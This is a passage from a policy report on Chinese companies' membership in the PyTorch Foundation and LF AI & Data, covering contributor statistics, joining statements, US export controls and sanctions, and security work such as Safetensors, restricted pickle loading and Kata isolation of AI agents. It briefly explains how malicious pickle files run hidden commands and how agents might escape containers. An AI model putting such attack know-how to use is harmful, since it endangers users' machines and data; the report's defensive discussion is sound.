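Huawei was not among the top 25 companies, and it joined the foundation a month after the period covered by the data. Yue and Nagle classed it as an app developer, but its Ascend business gives it the same reason as AMD or Intel to worry about losing support. Its later work on PrivateUse1 is what their theory would predict for a chip maker. The study is a draft. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which he and Yue said had no role in the analysis.

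Newer figures for vLLM suggest a much larger Chinese role. vLLM runs trained models for many users at once, and it moved from LF AI & Data to the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. About 33% of its contributors were in China, according to Ant Open Source's *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025). For SGLang, a rival program, the share was about 52%. Ant did not explain how it calculated these shares, and it has an interest in showing China's importance. The figures also count contributors by location rather than employer, so they would include a student in Beijing but leave out an Alibaba engineer in California.

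Other evidence makes a large Chinese share plausible. A separate plug-in that runs vLLM on Ascend chips had 83 contributors by July 2025, according to vLLM Ascend's *Maintainers and contributors* (2025). One of its four maintainers was Yikun Jiang, who also represents Huawei on the PyTorch Foundation's technical council. The release notes for vLLM 0.27.0, which had 561 commits from 242 people, list support for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Developers in any country may have written that support, but both companies have an obvious interest in it working well.

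A broader survey, Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025), attributed 37.4% of contributions across more than 170 projects to the United States and 18.7% to China. These shares are rough because Ant could read a location for only about a third of the accounts.

The latest figures for PyTorch itself measure activity but don't identify contributors' employers. For example, Simpson reported that contributors had closed more than 3,000 issues in one month. Commit shares from 2022 and 2023 are probably a poor guide to today's software, because projects can change quickly. The vLLM project merged 1,918 commits in June 2026 alone, or about 64 a day (vLLM, 2026).

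### Two safer ways to load a model

Developers share a model by publishing files that contain its weights. PyTorch has traditionally saved these files with pickle, a Python format that can store almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore hide a command in an ordinary-looking model. When someone loads the file, the command runs with that person's permissions and could steal passwords or install malware. The model may still work normally afterwards, so the victim has no reason to suspect an attack.

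Hugging Face created Safetensors so that loading a model's weights would not run code stored in the file. A Safetensors file starts with an index that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file contains only the numbers, which the loader copies into memory.

Chinese developers have widely adopted the Safetensors format. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 all come as Safetensors files, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have no visible role in the foundations. The Safetensors library can also load weights into Baidu's PaddlePaddle.

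The PyTorch Foundation can't take much credit for this, because all four companies released those models before Safetensors became one of its projects. Safetensors joined together with Meta's Helion, which The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation* mentions. Hugging Face had already made the format the default for saving models in its Transformers library. Safetensors files also tend to load faster, which gave developers who cared little about security a reason to switch. The foundation's role is to keep the format neutral now that so many competitors rely on it.

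In version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch changed its loading function to accept only weights and a short list of simple objects unless the user turns this restriction off. If a pickle file calls for anything else, PyTorch stops with an error. Developers had been able to turn on the restriction since 2022, but they had to know about it and remember to use it.

The change broke some older programs, because many saved files included other kinds of objects. PyTorch had displayed warnings in advance, and users can still approve particular objects or load a trusted file the old way. The maintainers could make this decision without Huawei and Meta agreeing on a text, and the change reached developers in both countries when they upgraded.

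Ji'an Zhou, a Chinese engineer who has worked on security at Alibaba Cloud, also helped make the restricted loader safer. He found and reported a way for an attacker to get around the restriction in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6 and disclosed it in April 2025. His bug report is probably the best example of practical safety cooperation between the two countries in these projects.

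Safe loading does not remove every risk. Some developers publish Python code alongside their weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, and a user who allows that code to run is again trusting its author. Safe loading also cannot detect hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights.

### Isolating AI agents

Ant Group works on the related problem of limiting the damage when an AI agent runs a harmful program. Cloud companies usually isolate programs in containers, which share the operating system's central part, the kernel. A flaw in the kernel may let a program escape its container and reach other customers' data. Kata Containers gives each container, or small group of containers, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so a program that escaped its container would still have to break out of the virtual machine.

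Kata began in 2017, when Intel and the start-up Hyper combined their code. Xu Wang, one of Hyper's founders, later joined Ant. The project belongs to the OpenInfra Foundation, which became part of the Linux Foundation in 2025, so work on Kata has mostly happened outside the two AI foundations.

In September 2025, Ant held a Kata meeting in Beijing with Huawei, China Mobile and Linaro, a British software company, according to OpenInfra's *Meet Ant Group*. The following month, Wang and Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA gave a joint talk near Paris on using Kata to secure AI programs. Ant's talks on agents in Shanghai in September 2026 covered tools including Kata and Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, according to the Linux Foundation. Kaiser spoke at the same event about combining Kata with graphics chips and encrypted memory, so engineers from Ant and NVIDIA evidently still work on the same software.

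Ant's work is the strongest example of a Chinese company helping to develop a safety measure rather than adopting one. Isolation makes it hard for an agent to damage the machine it runs on, but the agent can still send a fraudulent message or an unwanted payment if its owner has given it access to email or a bank account.

### Could defaults govern what models do?

Safe loading spread easily because it protects the people who install it. Developers in Hangzhou and Seattle both want to keep malware off their computers, and neither has to trust the other. A program can also check fairly reliably whether a file contains forbidden instructions. Isolation shares the first advantage, since operators want to stop agents from deleting their company's files.

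Norms about a model's behaviour are different. If vLLM blocked answers that would help someone make a pathogen, it would mostly protect people other than the operator, who would get slower service and some wrongly blocked answers. vLLM competes with SGLang on speed, so its maintainers would be reluctant to add such a filter for everyone. Any operator who wanted the dangerous answers could remove it.

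The maintainers would also have to decide what counts as harmful. A filter strict enough to satisfy China's rule on "core socialist values" would be unacceptable to most Western users. A narrow filter for biological weapons would cause less disagreement, because both governments oppose their spread. Even then, someone would have to distinguish dangerous advice from ordinary biology, and publishing the exact rules might help people evade them.

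Contributing code to PyTorch gives a company little influence over whether other developers release their models, because PyTorch trains a model the same way whether its developer plans to publish the weights, sell access or delete them.

Shared software could still make it easier to notice when a model hasn't been tested. The index of a Safetensors file has room for notes, so a developer could record which tests for dangerous capabilities the model had undergone and what they found. vLLM could then display a warning when a file had no such record. This would take little work, and companies choosing between models might begin to expect the record. But a developer could enter false results, and a warning wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. Chinese and American developers would also have to negotiate which tests to include, which they didn't have to do for safe loading.

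## What companies and foundation staff say the membership is for

Chinese companies' code for PyTorch mostly supports their own chips, and since 2023 supporting those chips has also been the main reason they give for joining. They rarely mention safety. Public statements are weak evidence of motive because a company chooses what to put in them, but readers can check them against what the company spends money on and what it leaves out.

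### Nine joining statements

The table covers nine occasions on which a large Chinese company joined LF AI & Data or the PyTorch Foundation. It excludes OPPO, smaller members and the Agentic AI Foundation. The 2018 statements come from Linux Foundation announcements in March and August.

| Company | Joined | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | LF Deep Learning, 2018 | It wanted to help global collaboration and would donate EDL |
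| Huawei | LF Deep Learning, 2018 | Deep learning improves consumers' experience and helps customers go digital |
| Tencent | LF Deep Learning, 2018 | It wanted to drive collaboration and would donate Angel |
| ZTE | LF Deep Learning, 2018 | It sells AI and big-data products to telecom operators |
| DiDi | LF Deep Learning, 2018 | The foundation gives open-source developers a space to innovate |
| Huawei | PyTorch Foundation, 2023 | It wanted to work with other members and reach a wider audience |
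| Alibaba Cloud | PyTorch Foundation, 2026 | It wanted PyTorch to work smoothly on all hardware |
| Cambricon | PyTorch Foundation, 2026 | It wanted PyTorch to work natively on more kinds of chip |
| Ant Group | PyTorch Foundation, 2026 | It wanted to make AI easier to build and adopt |

None of the nine statements mentions AI safety or responsible AI. The closest thing to a mention is a set of talks on isolating AI agents that Ant gave at the conference where it joined.

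Ten non-Chinese companies, including Intel, Red Hat and Orange, also gave statements in 2018, and none of them mentioned safety either. About a year later, Orange was leading the foundation's work on AI principles and Tencent was co-chairing the committee, so a joining statement is a poor predictor of what a company will do as a member. The omission does suggest that none of the companies considered safety a good way to explain the membership fee.

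The reasons became more specific over time. In 2018 the companies spoke about collaboration in general terms, and ZTE's statement was an advertisement. By 2023 the focus had shifted to hardware. The PyTorch Foundation announced that Huawei would keep optimising PyTorch to get the most out of its Ascend chips. It also said that Huawei would help set policies defining the foundation's "technical vision, and direction", while Huawei's own executive talked about openness and shared success.

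The companies say less about improving their standing abroad. Ant's chief technology officer called membership a step in the company's "long-term participation in global open-source collaboration", according to the Linux Foundation. No company said it hoped membership in a respected American foundation would make foreign customers trust it more, although this would be an obvious benefit.

The statements about chips are the most believable, because Huawei and Cambricon have paid engineers to do the work they describe. Hsiao (2026), in *Cambricon takes a PyTorch Foundation board seat*, similarly presented Cambricon's move as part of a turn to software by China's chip makers. But Huawei didn't mention US export controls, which are a large part of why it needs its own chips to work with everyone's software. If a company can leave out a motive that important, its failure to mention safety doesn't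 prove that nobody there cared about it.

### Why companies donate their software

Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software between May 2018 and October 2022. All but one, PyTorch, went to LF AI & Data. He collected 40 of the donors' presentations to the technical council and 37 blog posts about the donations, and received questionnaires from the maintainers of 16 projects. He also interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation staff members. Such interviews can reveal reasons that a press office would leave out.

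All 16 respondents said that attracting new contributors was important. About 13 said open governance was important, 12 said their company's reputation was, and 10 said influencing industry standards was (counts converted from percentages). The foundations' executive director told Osborne that every donor wants its project to become "the de facto project for its given functionality".

Some reasons were much less strategic. Two maintainers of Kedro, a data-science tool from the consultancy McKinsey, liked the move because it let them use Slack and Discord, which were forbidden or hard to get approved at work. The maintainer of Ludwig, which came from Uber, donated the project to keep it going after he left the company. Managers made the decision in about seven of the 16 cases, and developers pushed for it in about six. A donation by Tencent or Baidu could also have been one employee's idea,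 so it is risky to assume that each donation reflects a national or even a corporate strategy.

Seven of the 43 donations came from Chinese organisations. They were Angel, EDL, Adlik, Milvus, DiDi's DELTA, OpenBytes from the start-up Graviti, and FlagAI from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Osborne didn't interview maintainers of any of these projects, so the study has no direct evidence of what Chinese donors wanted. Ludwig's maintainer said that companies avoid contributing to software that a possible competitor started, because they don't trust it to be fully open. This probably applies even more strongly to Chinese donors, since an American company could easily have the same worry about Tencent's software and political concerns as well.

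Osborne sorted his findings into 25 motives, none of which was safety. The closest was better software quality. The donations included IBM's three safety toolkits, but he didn't interview anyone from those projects, whose maintainers would have been the most likely to talk about safety. The study therefore shows that safety is not a common reason to donate software, but IBM may still have donated its toolkits for that reason.

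The sample is small, and people who were happy with their donation may have been more willing to answer. A British research council paid for the study, but Osborne disclosed that he was a Linux Foundation contractor at the time. He also led the commit study of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers and co-wrote the Model Openness Framework, so the research on these foundations depends heavily on one person with ties to them.

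### The Paris forum of May 2025

Osborne later joined the Linux Foundation's research staff and wrote *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an account of a meeting where Chinese and Western participants discussed these subjects directly. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects much as the Linux Foundation does, and GOSIM, a volunteer-run series of open-source conferences, held the meeting, called the Open Source AI Strategy Forum, in Paris on 5 May 2025. Osborne reported that participants came from companies, universities, civil society and open-source foundations. Alibaba presented its Qwen3 models, and Anni Lai of Futurewei was among the contributors to his account.

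The forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Participants could speak more freely than in a press release, but outsiders can't tell whether a remark came from Huawei, a German civil servant or a student.

Panellists named export controls on AI models, diverging regulations and political tension as obstacles to working together. One warned that if governments restricted the distribution of software, developers could build "50 PyTorchs". Western panellists admitted that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 had surprised them, and two Chinese panellists replied that people outside China hadn't been able to see enough of what Chinese researchers were doing. The panel blamed language and distance for gaps in what each side knew about the other.

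A survey by the Linux Foundation (2025) found that 28% of respondents named geopolitical tension as a top barrier to global AI collaboration, behind lack of resources (35%) and concerns about intellectual property (34%). In Asia-Pacific, which includes many countries besides China, 36% named geopolitical tension. Sixty percent of all respondents called foundations key to the future of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can develop and control without depending much on others. That answer favored the interests of the survey's publishers, which included LF AI & Data and Futurewei, according to *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

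On safety, the forum proposed developing shared open-source tests and benchmarks. Participants wanted these to help businesses in regulated industries trust open models and to help developers comply with laws such as the EU AI Act. They pointed to existing tools, including Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute and Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. None of the four testing tools that Osborne listed came from a Chinese organisation. The proposal had no lead organisation, budget or deadline, and it didn't single out dangerous capabilities.

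Another panellist gave the example of Perplexity, an American search company that had to remove political censorship from DeepSeek's models and explain this to its customers before they would trust the product. The censorship that Perplexity removed as a defect was close to what Chinese rules require, so a common test would run into the same political disagreement as a common filter.

Little seems to have come of the forum's call for safety benchmarks. Osborne (2025) repeated it that July in *Charting a path forward for global collaboration in open source AI*, again without saying who would write the benchmarks. The nearest later work at LF AI & Data is its April 2026 list of existing tools. The forum's call for open standards for AI agents has fared better, since the Agentic AI Foundation now does that work with Huawei and Alibaba as members. There was commercial demand for agent standards,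 and companies were already building them.

### China's own foundations and frameworks

The Chinese government treats open source as industrial policy. The 14th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2021, was the first to mention it. That November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a target of two or three open-source communities with international influence by 2025. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits. These policies give companies a reason to be visible in foreign projects as well as domestic ones, because a community can't have international influence if only Chinese developers use it.

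China also has its own foundation, the OpenAtom Foundation, which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent helped found in Beijing in June 2020. The ministry supervises it. Huawei has given it two large projects, the device operating system OpenHarmony and the server operating system openEuler. Neither is an AI framework, but they show that Huawei can run major shared software through a Chinese foundation. US sanctions can't easily stop Huawei from hosting projects there. Foreign companies may wonder how independent a foundation under a Chinese ministry can be.

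Baidu and Huawei began developing PyTorch's Chinese rivals, PaddlePaddle and MindSpore, for ordinary commercial reasons rather than in response to US sanctions. Baidu published PaddlePaddle's code in 2016, before PyTorch was public, and Huawei announced MindSpore in October 2018, seven months before the US put the company on the Entity List. The sanctions then made MindSpore more valuable to Huawei as insurance.

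Neither framework was among the 43 donations that Osborne studied. Baidu did donate a useful tool, EDL, but kept control of its framework, PaddlePaddle. EDL relied on PaddlePaddle for its fault tolerance, so developers who adopted it would have had a reason to try the framework. Google also kept control of TensorFlow, so this behaviour is better explained by the value of owning a framework than by anything specific to China.

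### Commitment or insurance?

The Chinese memberships may be a lasting commitment, or they may be a hedge by companies that are using PyTorch for as long as they can while they build separate software in China.

The argument that these companies are committed rests mainly on the money and work they have put in and the extra work they would face if they left. Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon have each promised to pay the highest membership fee for at least two years, and Huawei has spent years getting its changes into PyTorch's shared code. A company that kept its own version instead would have to repair it after every release. Boehm's *Navigating AI and Digital Sovereignty Through Open Governance* cites a Linux Foundation survey of 367 European organisations, in which 48% kept private forks (their own modified copies of open-source projects). A typical organisation with private forks spent 311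 hours per release keeping them patched, and those that used forks most heavily spent close to 3,000. PyTorch is much larger than most projects, so maintaining a separate version would probably take Huawei far more work.

After the Shanghai conference in September 2026, the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements* included a call for talks at a second event in China, to be held in Beijing on 12 December.

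Alternatives already exist and their owners keep paying for them, which is evidence of a hedge. Alibaba Cloud maintains its own distribution of PyTorch, which closely follows the shared version, according to the PyTorch Foundation. Alibaba has good technical reasons for this, but the team that maintains it could also keep PyTorch going inside the company if Alibaba lost access to the foundation. In Shanghai, Huawei talked about making the Chinese and global "AI technology stacks" work together, which assumes that there will be two. At the Paris forum, a panellist praised a different response to the worry about depending on an American institution, the China–ASEAN AI Open Source Alliance, in which each country hosts the shared tools so that no single country controls them.

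Some in Britain, as in China, want a fallback in case of American restrictions. OpenUK, a British open-source association, has called for a UK version of the Linux Foundation, and its chief executive pointed to American export controls on chips and AI, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*. If allies of the United States want a fallback, Huawei can be expected to have one too.

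The two readings are compatible, and Huawei fits both. It seems committed to PyTorch for as long as most of its customers' programs use it, and it keeps MindSpore in case it can no longer use PyTorch. Its commitment is to the software more than to the foundation, so a safety default in PyTorch is fairly likely to reach Chinese users, while a safety working group that depends on Huawei staff attending is more likely to falter. Whether Huawei's newest Ascend features arrive first in PyTorch or in MindSpore would be a useful sign of which it favors.

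### Neutrality and the price of a seat

The Linux Foundation justifies itself by arguing that competitors will work together on software that none of them owns. It made the same argument about countries in August 2020, after President Trump issued executive orders against WeChat and TikTok. Its *Open Source Collaboration is a Global Endeavor* (2020) described members as "clear that they desire to continue collaborating with their peers around the world". One would expect the foundation to say this because it depends on those members' fees, but Huawei and ZTE have kept paying for another six years, which suggests that the description was correct for at least those two.

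The main criticism is that large vendors, such as chip makers, can buy the best seats, while a small research group can't afford a Platinum place at the PyTorch Foundation. Osborne cited research showing that foundations don't always stop large companies from dominating a project. In OpenStack, a set of cloud-computing projects, about 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits. One maintainer told Osborne that the original inventors were still in charge after the donation in every project the maintainer had seen.

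The foundations reply that fees buy a say over budgets, not code, and PyTorch's charter supports them. This is only a partial answer, because large vendors can also afford the engineers who earn influence over code. Boehm, who works for the Linux Foundation's European arm, argued that organisations should take part in governance because it helps them influence the software they depend on. That is good advice for companies with staff to spare, but it implies that those who can't take part will have less influence.

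Selling seats to anyone who can pay helps Chinese companies such as Huawei, which would find it harder to meet a requirement based on trust or political alignment. But competitors can buy seats on the same terms. Three more companies, Nebius, Nscale and Shopify, became Platinum members of the PyTorch Foundation on 20 October 2026. If their directors were not already among the thirteen listed that month, the board will grow to sixteen, and the three Chinese directors alone will no longer be able to block the removal of PyTorch's lead maintainer.

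### Does anyone call this a safety channel?

No company in the nine announcements described the foundations as a place for Americans and Chinese to talk about AI safety, and neither did the Linux Foundation in its 2020 statement. The nearest remark came from a panellist in Paris who called open source "a new kind of diplomacy", but the panel was discussing how countries can depend less on foreign technology.

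Another panel in Paris came somewhat closer to a safety argument. Its members saw open source as a way for researchers around the world to discuss the latest capabilities, so that the next DeepSeek would surprise fewer people. This could help with safety, since governments that misjudge each other's progress may take more risks to keep up, but the panellists presented it as a way to follow research.

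The idea of a US–Chinese safety channel therefore comes from outside observers, who base it on who belongs to the foundations and what members could do there. Members have not announced it as a purpose. Staying quiet about such a purpose might spare the companies some political attention, but it also leaves nobody with a budget or mandate to pursue it.

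## What US and Chinese law allow, and how the foundations have met political pressure

A safety working group is useful only if its members can legally talk to each other. US export law lets Americans share nearly any software with Huawei as long as they share it with everyone. This works well for open-source projects but badly for some kinds of safety work, and Chinese law adds a separate difficulty.

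### The Entity List and published software

The Entity List names organisations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list and added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on 16 May 2019. Since then, anyone sending Huawei an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations has generally needed a licence, and BIS said it would presume against granting one.

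The regulations cover information as well as goods. "Technology" includes what someone needs to know to develop, produce or use a product, and a person can release it by speaking, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). An American engineer may therefore need a licence to describe an unpublished design to a Huawei engineer over the phone.

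Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software and technology fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website is enough. PyTorch's code is public on GitHub, so a Huawei engineer can download it without anyone needing a licence. Encryption software has an extra condition, but since 2021 projects have had to email the government only about non-standard cryptography, according to Linux Foundation's *Understanding US Export Controls and Open Source Projects (2021 Update)* (2021).

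A week after BIS listed Huawei, Linux Foundation (2019) used this rule to explain why the company could stay. It said the regulations did not cover working together on open-source code, attending meetings in person or by phone, taking training or paying membership fees. Futurewei's position was simpler because the listing covered only affiliates outside the United States. But if Futurewei passed unpublished American technology to its affiliates in Shenzhen, the transfer would be subject to the same rules as any other export.

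The published-software exclusion looks fairly secure. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, removing it would be a major change of policy, and EU export law has a similar exclusion. But since 2020 the US rule has had an exception that keeps export controls on some published files that a machine can use directly to make firearms. The Commerce Department could write a comparable exception for the weights of a dangerous AI model, and it doesn't have to consult the public before changing its export rules. An exception for ordinary PyTorch code is much less likely, because much of the harm would fall on American companies.

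### Why closed standards bodies were hit harder

Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who works with standards organisations, expected the Huawei listing to have a significant effect on most of them but a negligible effect on most open-source projects. *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* (2019) attributes the difference to when the work becomes public. Standards organisations usually write drafts in members-only meetings and web platforms before publishing them. Open-source developers discuss their work in public and post each change as they make it. A draft specification was therefore unpublished technology when Huawei's engineers saw it, whereas a proposed change to PyTorch was already public.

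Updegrove advised organisations that they could let Huawei join and could listen to anything it said. He advised them not to discuss American technology with it in private or show it drafts and minutes from closed meetings, even if they planned to publish the work later. He thought Huawei could take part in open-source development if the discussion stayed in public forums. This was stricter than the Linux Foundation's statement, which put meetings in general outside the regulations. Under both views, Huawei can take part in most of the working groups at LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation, because anyone may join their calls and the exclusion covers material distributed at meetings open to the interested public.

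Commerce spent five years repairing the damage to standards work.

| Date | What Commerce allowed |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Work with Huawei on 5G standards, under a temporary licence |
| June 2020 | Release of low-level technology to Huawei in a standards organisation |
| September 2022 | The same for other companies on the Entity List, with software and cryptography added |
| July 2024 | Removal of such releases from the regulations altogether |

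"Low-level" here mostly means items not on the Commerce Department's detailed control list, or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons. The releases must also serve a standard that is already public or that its drafters intend to publish.

American companies had pushed for these changes. According to Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), some had stopped sharing information in standards groups because listed companies were present, and standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. The 2022 rule hadn't solved this, partly because it lifted only the restrictions under the list's main provision, and Commerce had added more than 400 entities under other provisions since June 2020.

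The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, concluded that the danger of losing American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to companies on its Entity List. In effect, it decided that some technical work with Huawei was good for national security. The bureau was concerned mainly with American influence rather than safety, though one commenter warned that listed companies shut out of a group might not report security flaws they found.

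The 2024 rule probably also helps the foundations draft their own documents. It defines a standard as any document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, which seems to describe the Responsible Generative AI Framework. If so, an American engineer and a Huawei engineer could exchange unpublished low-level technology while writing the framework's next version.

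### Five exchanges with a listed company

Suppose an American AI company deals with Huawei in the five ways below. (The company is invented, and a real one would want a lawyer.)

| Exchange | Licence needed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company posts a code change on GitHub, and Huawei reviews it there | No | The code and the discussion are public |
| Both pay membership fees to the same foundation | No | A fee is not software or technology |
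| Their engineers discuss unpublished code on a private call | Usually | Speech can release technology |
| The company warns Huawei of a flaw before the fix is public | Unclear | The warning isn't public yet, though it soon will be |
| The company gives Huawei a secret test for dangerous capabilities | Almost certainly | Nobody intends to publish the test |

The 2024 rule should cover the private call if the engineers are working on a standard, such as a public format for recording test results. It won't cover the American explaining how her company made its unreleased training code faster. AMD can discuss its plans privately with PyTorch's maintainers with little legal risk, but such meetings are risky for Huawei unless everything the American side says is already public. Open working groups are therefore worth more to Huawei than to its competitors.

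Developers who find a serious flaw often tell large users privately so that those users can prepare before attackers learn of it. This early warning is the hardest case. The Linux Foundation defended the practice in 2019, saying publication typically follows within about two weeks. It relied on a part of section 734.7 about work that someone submits intending to make it public if accepted.

That part of the rule lists who may receive such work: co-authors, editors and reviewers of publications, researchers doing fundamental research, and organisers of open conferences. In its argument, the Linux Foundation treats the programmers who accept a fix somewhat like editors. But a company that receives a warning because it uses the software doesn't fit that description. The list may not be complete, since the regulation introduces its examples with "such as", and this helps the foundation's case.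 However, Commerce's temporary licence of May 2019 expressly allowed people to tell Huawei about security flaws, which would have been unnecessary if every such disclosure were already outside the rules. The foundation's reading is reasonable, but a cautious lawyer might not rely on it.

It is easier for Huawei to give warnings than to receive them. Updegrove saw no problem with Americans listening to what Huawei told them, so a Huawei engineer could report a flaw in PyTorch. The maintainers would have to be more careful about their replies until the fix was public.

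The secret test has the worst prospects. It might contain 500 questions about producing a dangerous pathogen, with expert answers. Publishing it would bring it within the exclusion, but would also give anyone the answers. Developers could then train their models on the questions, in which case the scores would mean little.

The company could try to use the exemption for standards. Two foundations might publish a standard that requires a test of this kind, and the exemption covers procedures for checking that products meet a standard. But the exemption applies only to low-level technology, and Commerce controls technology for producing many dangerous pathogens more strictly. So the company would need a licence, and it would be unlikely to get one to work with Huawei. Working with Alibaba, which isn't known to be on the Entity List, would be easier, but the controls on pathogen technology would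 still apply.

### Safety work that has to stay private

The exclusion protects public information, but some of the most useful safety information is too dangerous to publish. Examples include tests like this one, working cyberattacks, new ways to get around a model's safeguards, and details of how a particular model failed. An open-source foundation cannot offer special legal protection for any of these.

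A foundation could still host part of the work. Huawei and an American company could publish a common test method, a format for reporting results and a score at which a developer should delay release, while each kept its own questions secret. Sharing a published report that a model had failed would also be lawful. But Huawei would have to trust that the American company's questions were as hard as its own, because it could not check them. Governments could exchange the questions or license a few laboratories to do so, but the sensitive work would then happen outside the foundation.

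The law therefore pushes members towards subjects such as safe loading, documentation and the isolation of AI agents. Work on these subjects is useful, but it mostly leaves out the risks of highly capable models.

### WeChat, TikTok and the Russian maintainers

The next political shock after the Huawei listing came in August 2020, when President Trump issued orders against WeChat and TikTok. On 18 September the Commerce Department announced which transactions it would prohibit. The Linux Foundation responded the same day in *Open Source Collaboration is a Global Endeavor, Part 2* (2020), saying that nothing in the orders stopped its communities from working openly with Tencent and ByteDance. US courts blocked the main restrictions, and President Biden revoked the orders the following year. Tencent kept its top-tier membership of LF AI & Data until at least January 2022, so the orders did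 no visible harm there. But they were a weak test of how the foundations handle political pressure, because they targeted apps and hardly affected the companies' engineers.

The Linux Foundation faced a harder case in October 2024, when the developers who run the Linux kernel removed about a dozen people with Russian ties from the list of maintainers. The developers gave little explanation at first. Three months later, the foundation set out the law in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). The Linux news site LWN linked this guidance to the removals in *The Linux Foundation on global regulations and sanctions* (2025).

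The guidance concerned sanctions from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. While the Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, Treasury's main sanctions list restricts nearly all dealings with a company, including payments, contracts and services. Treasury has no general exemption for public software, and it can penalise people who break the rules unknowingly. The sanctions also cover any business at least half owned by listed parties, even if it isn't listed itself.

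The Linux Foundation explained how a programmer may handle a patch from someone at a sanctioned company. She may generally read an unsolicited patch, improve it and use it, but she shouldn't discuss it with the sender, because her advice could count as a service to the company. If the patch helps the company's own products, even using it is likely to be a problem. The foundation gave the example of a driver for a sanctioned company's processor, and said the patch would still be a problem if it arrived through a third party.

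The example closely resembles Huawei's role at the PyTorch Foundation. If Treasury sanctioned Huawei in this way, the foundation would have to give up the company's fee and director, and American engineers would have to stop talking with Huawei's staff about how PyTorch connects to Ascend chips. Huawei could still download PyTorch, but its participation in the working groups would end almost immediately. Treasury doesn't seem to have taken this step, since Huawei still had its seat on the PyTorch board in October 2026.

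The Linux Foundation called the situation disappointing and asked governments for clear exemptions, but told developers that sanctions "are not optional". The foundation treats its members neutrally as far as US law allows. It defended Huawei in 2019 because it thought the law supported Huawei's position. If the Treasury later sanctioned a Chinese company, that company should expect the same treatment as the Russians.

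### Which lists the Chinese members are on

The Pentagon publishes a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies, often known as the 1260H list after its legal section number. The table compares this list with the Entity List for the six main Chinese technology companies in this field.

| Company | Entity List | Pentagon's list, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Since May 2019 | Yes |
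| Cambricon | Since December 2022 | Not under its own name |
| ZTE | 2016 to 2017 | No known listing |
| Tencent | No known listing | Yes, since 2025 |
| Alibaba | No known listing | Yes, new in 2026 |
| Baidu | No known listing | Yes, new in 2026 |

In April 2018, weeks after ZTE helped found the LF Deep Learning Foundation, the Commerce Department barred it from receiving any American exports because it had broken an earlier settlement. The order nearly shut the company down before Commerce lifted it that July. ZTE remained a member throughout and was still on the board eight years later.

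The US Commerce Department put Cambricon on the Entity List for its ties to organisations that support the Chinese military, as International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022) reports. It also restricted the company's access to some foreign products made with American chip technology. Nearly four years later, the PyTorch Foundation admitted Cambricon to its highest membership tier. Evidently, being on the Entity List doesn't stop a company from joining a foundation or force an existing member out.

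The Pentagon's list has less legal force. It doesn't prohibit anyone from sharing a board with Alibaba, but since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has generally been unable to sign contracts directly with listed companies. In *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), Cleary Trade Watch expected the immediate effect to be limited. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (2026) describes a listing as a red flag that can come before tougher trade restrictions.

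The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only two grounds for listing Alibaba and Baidu. Both companies are indirectly affiliated with the agency that oversees state-owned companies, and both are affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that both reject the military label. Tencent and Huawei are also on the list, according to Executive Gov. Three months after the Pentagon listed Alibaba, the PyTorch Foundation celebrated the company's membership on stage in Shanghai.

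Diplomacy affects these lists as much as evidence does. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a US committee approved more than 100 additions to the Entity List in 2025, including DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held them back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. China retaliated after the Pentagon's update by banning exports of goods with military uses to ten American organisations, including drone makers and two rare-earth companies (all ten are named in Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*, 2026). None of the ten has a seat on the foundations' boards, so the dispute has so far not directly involved the foundations.

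### What members of Congress have asked for

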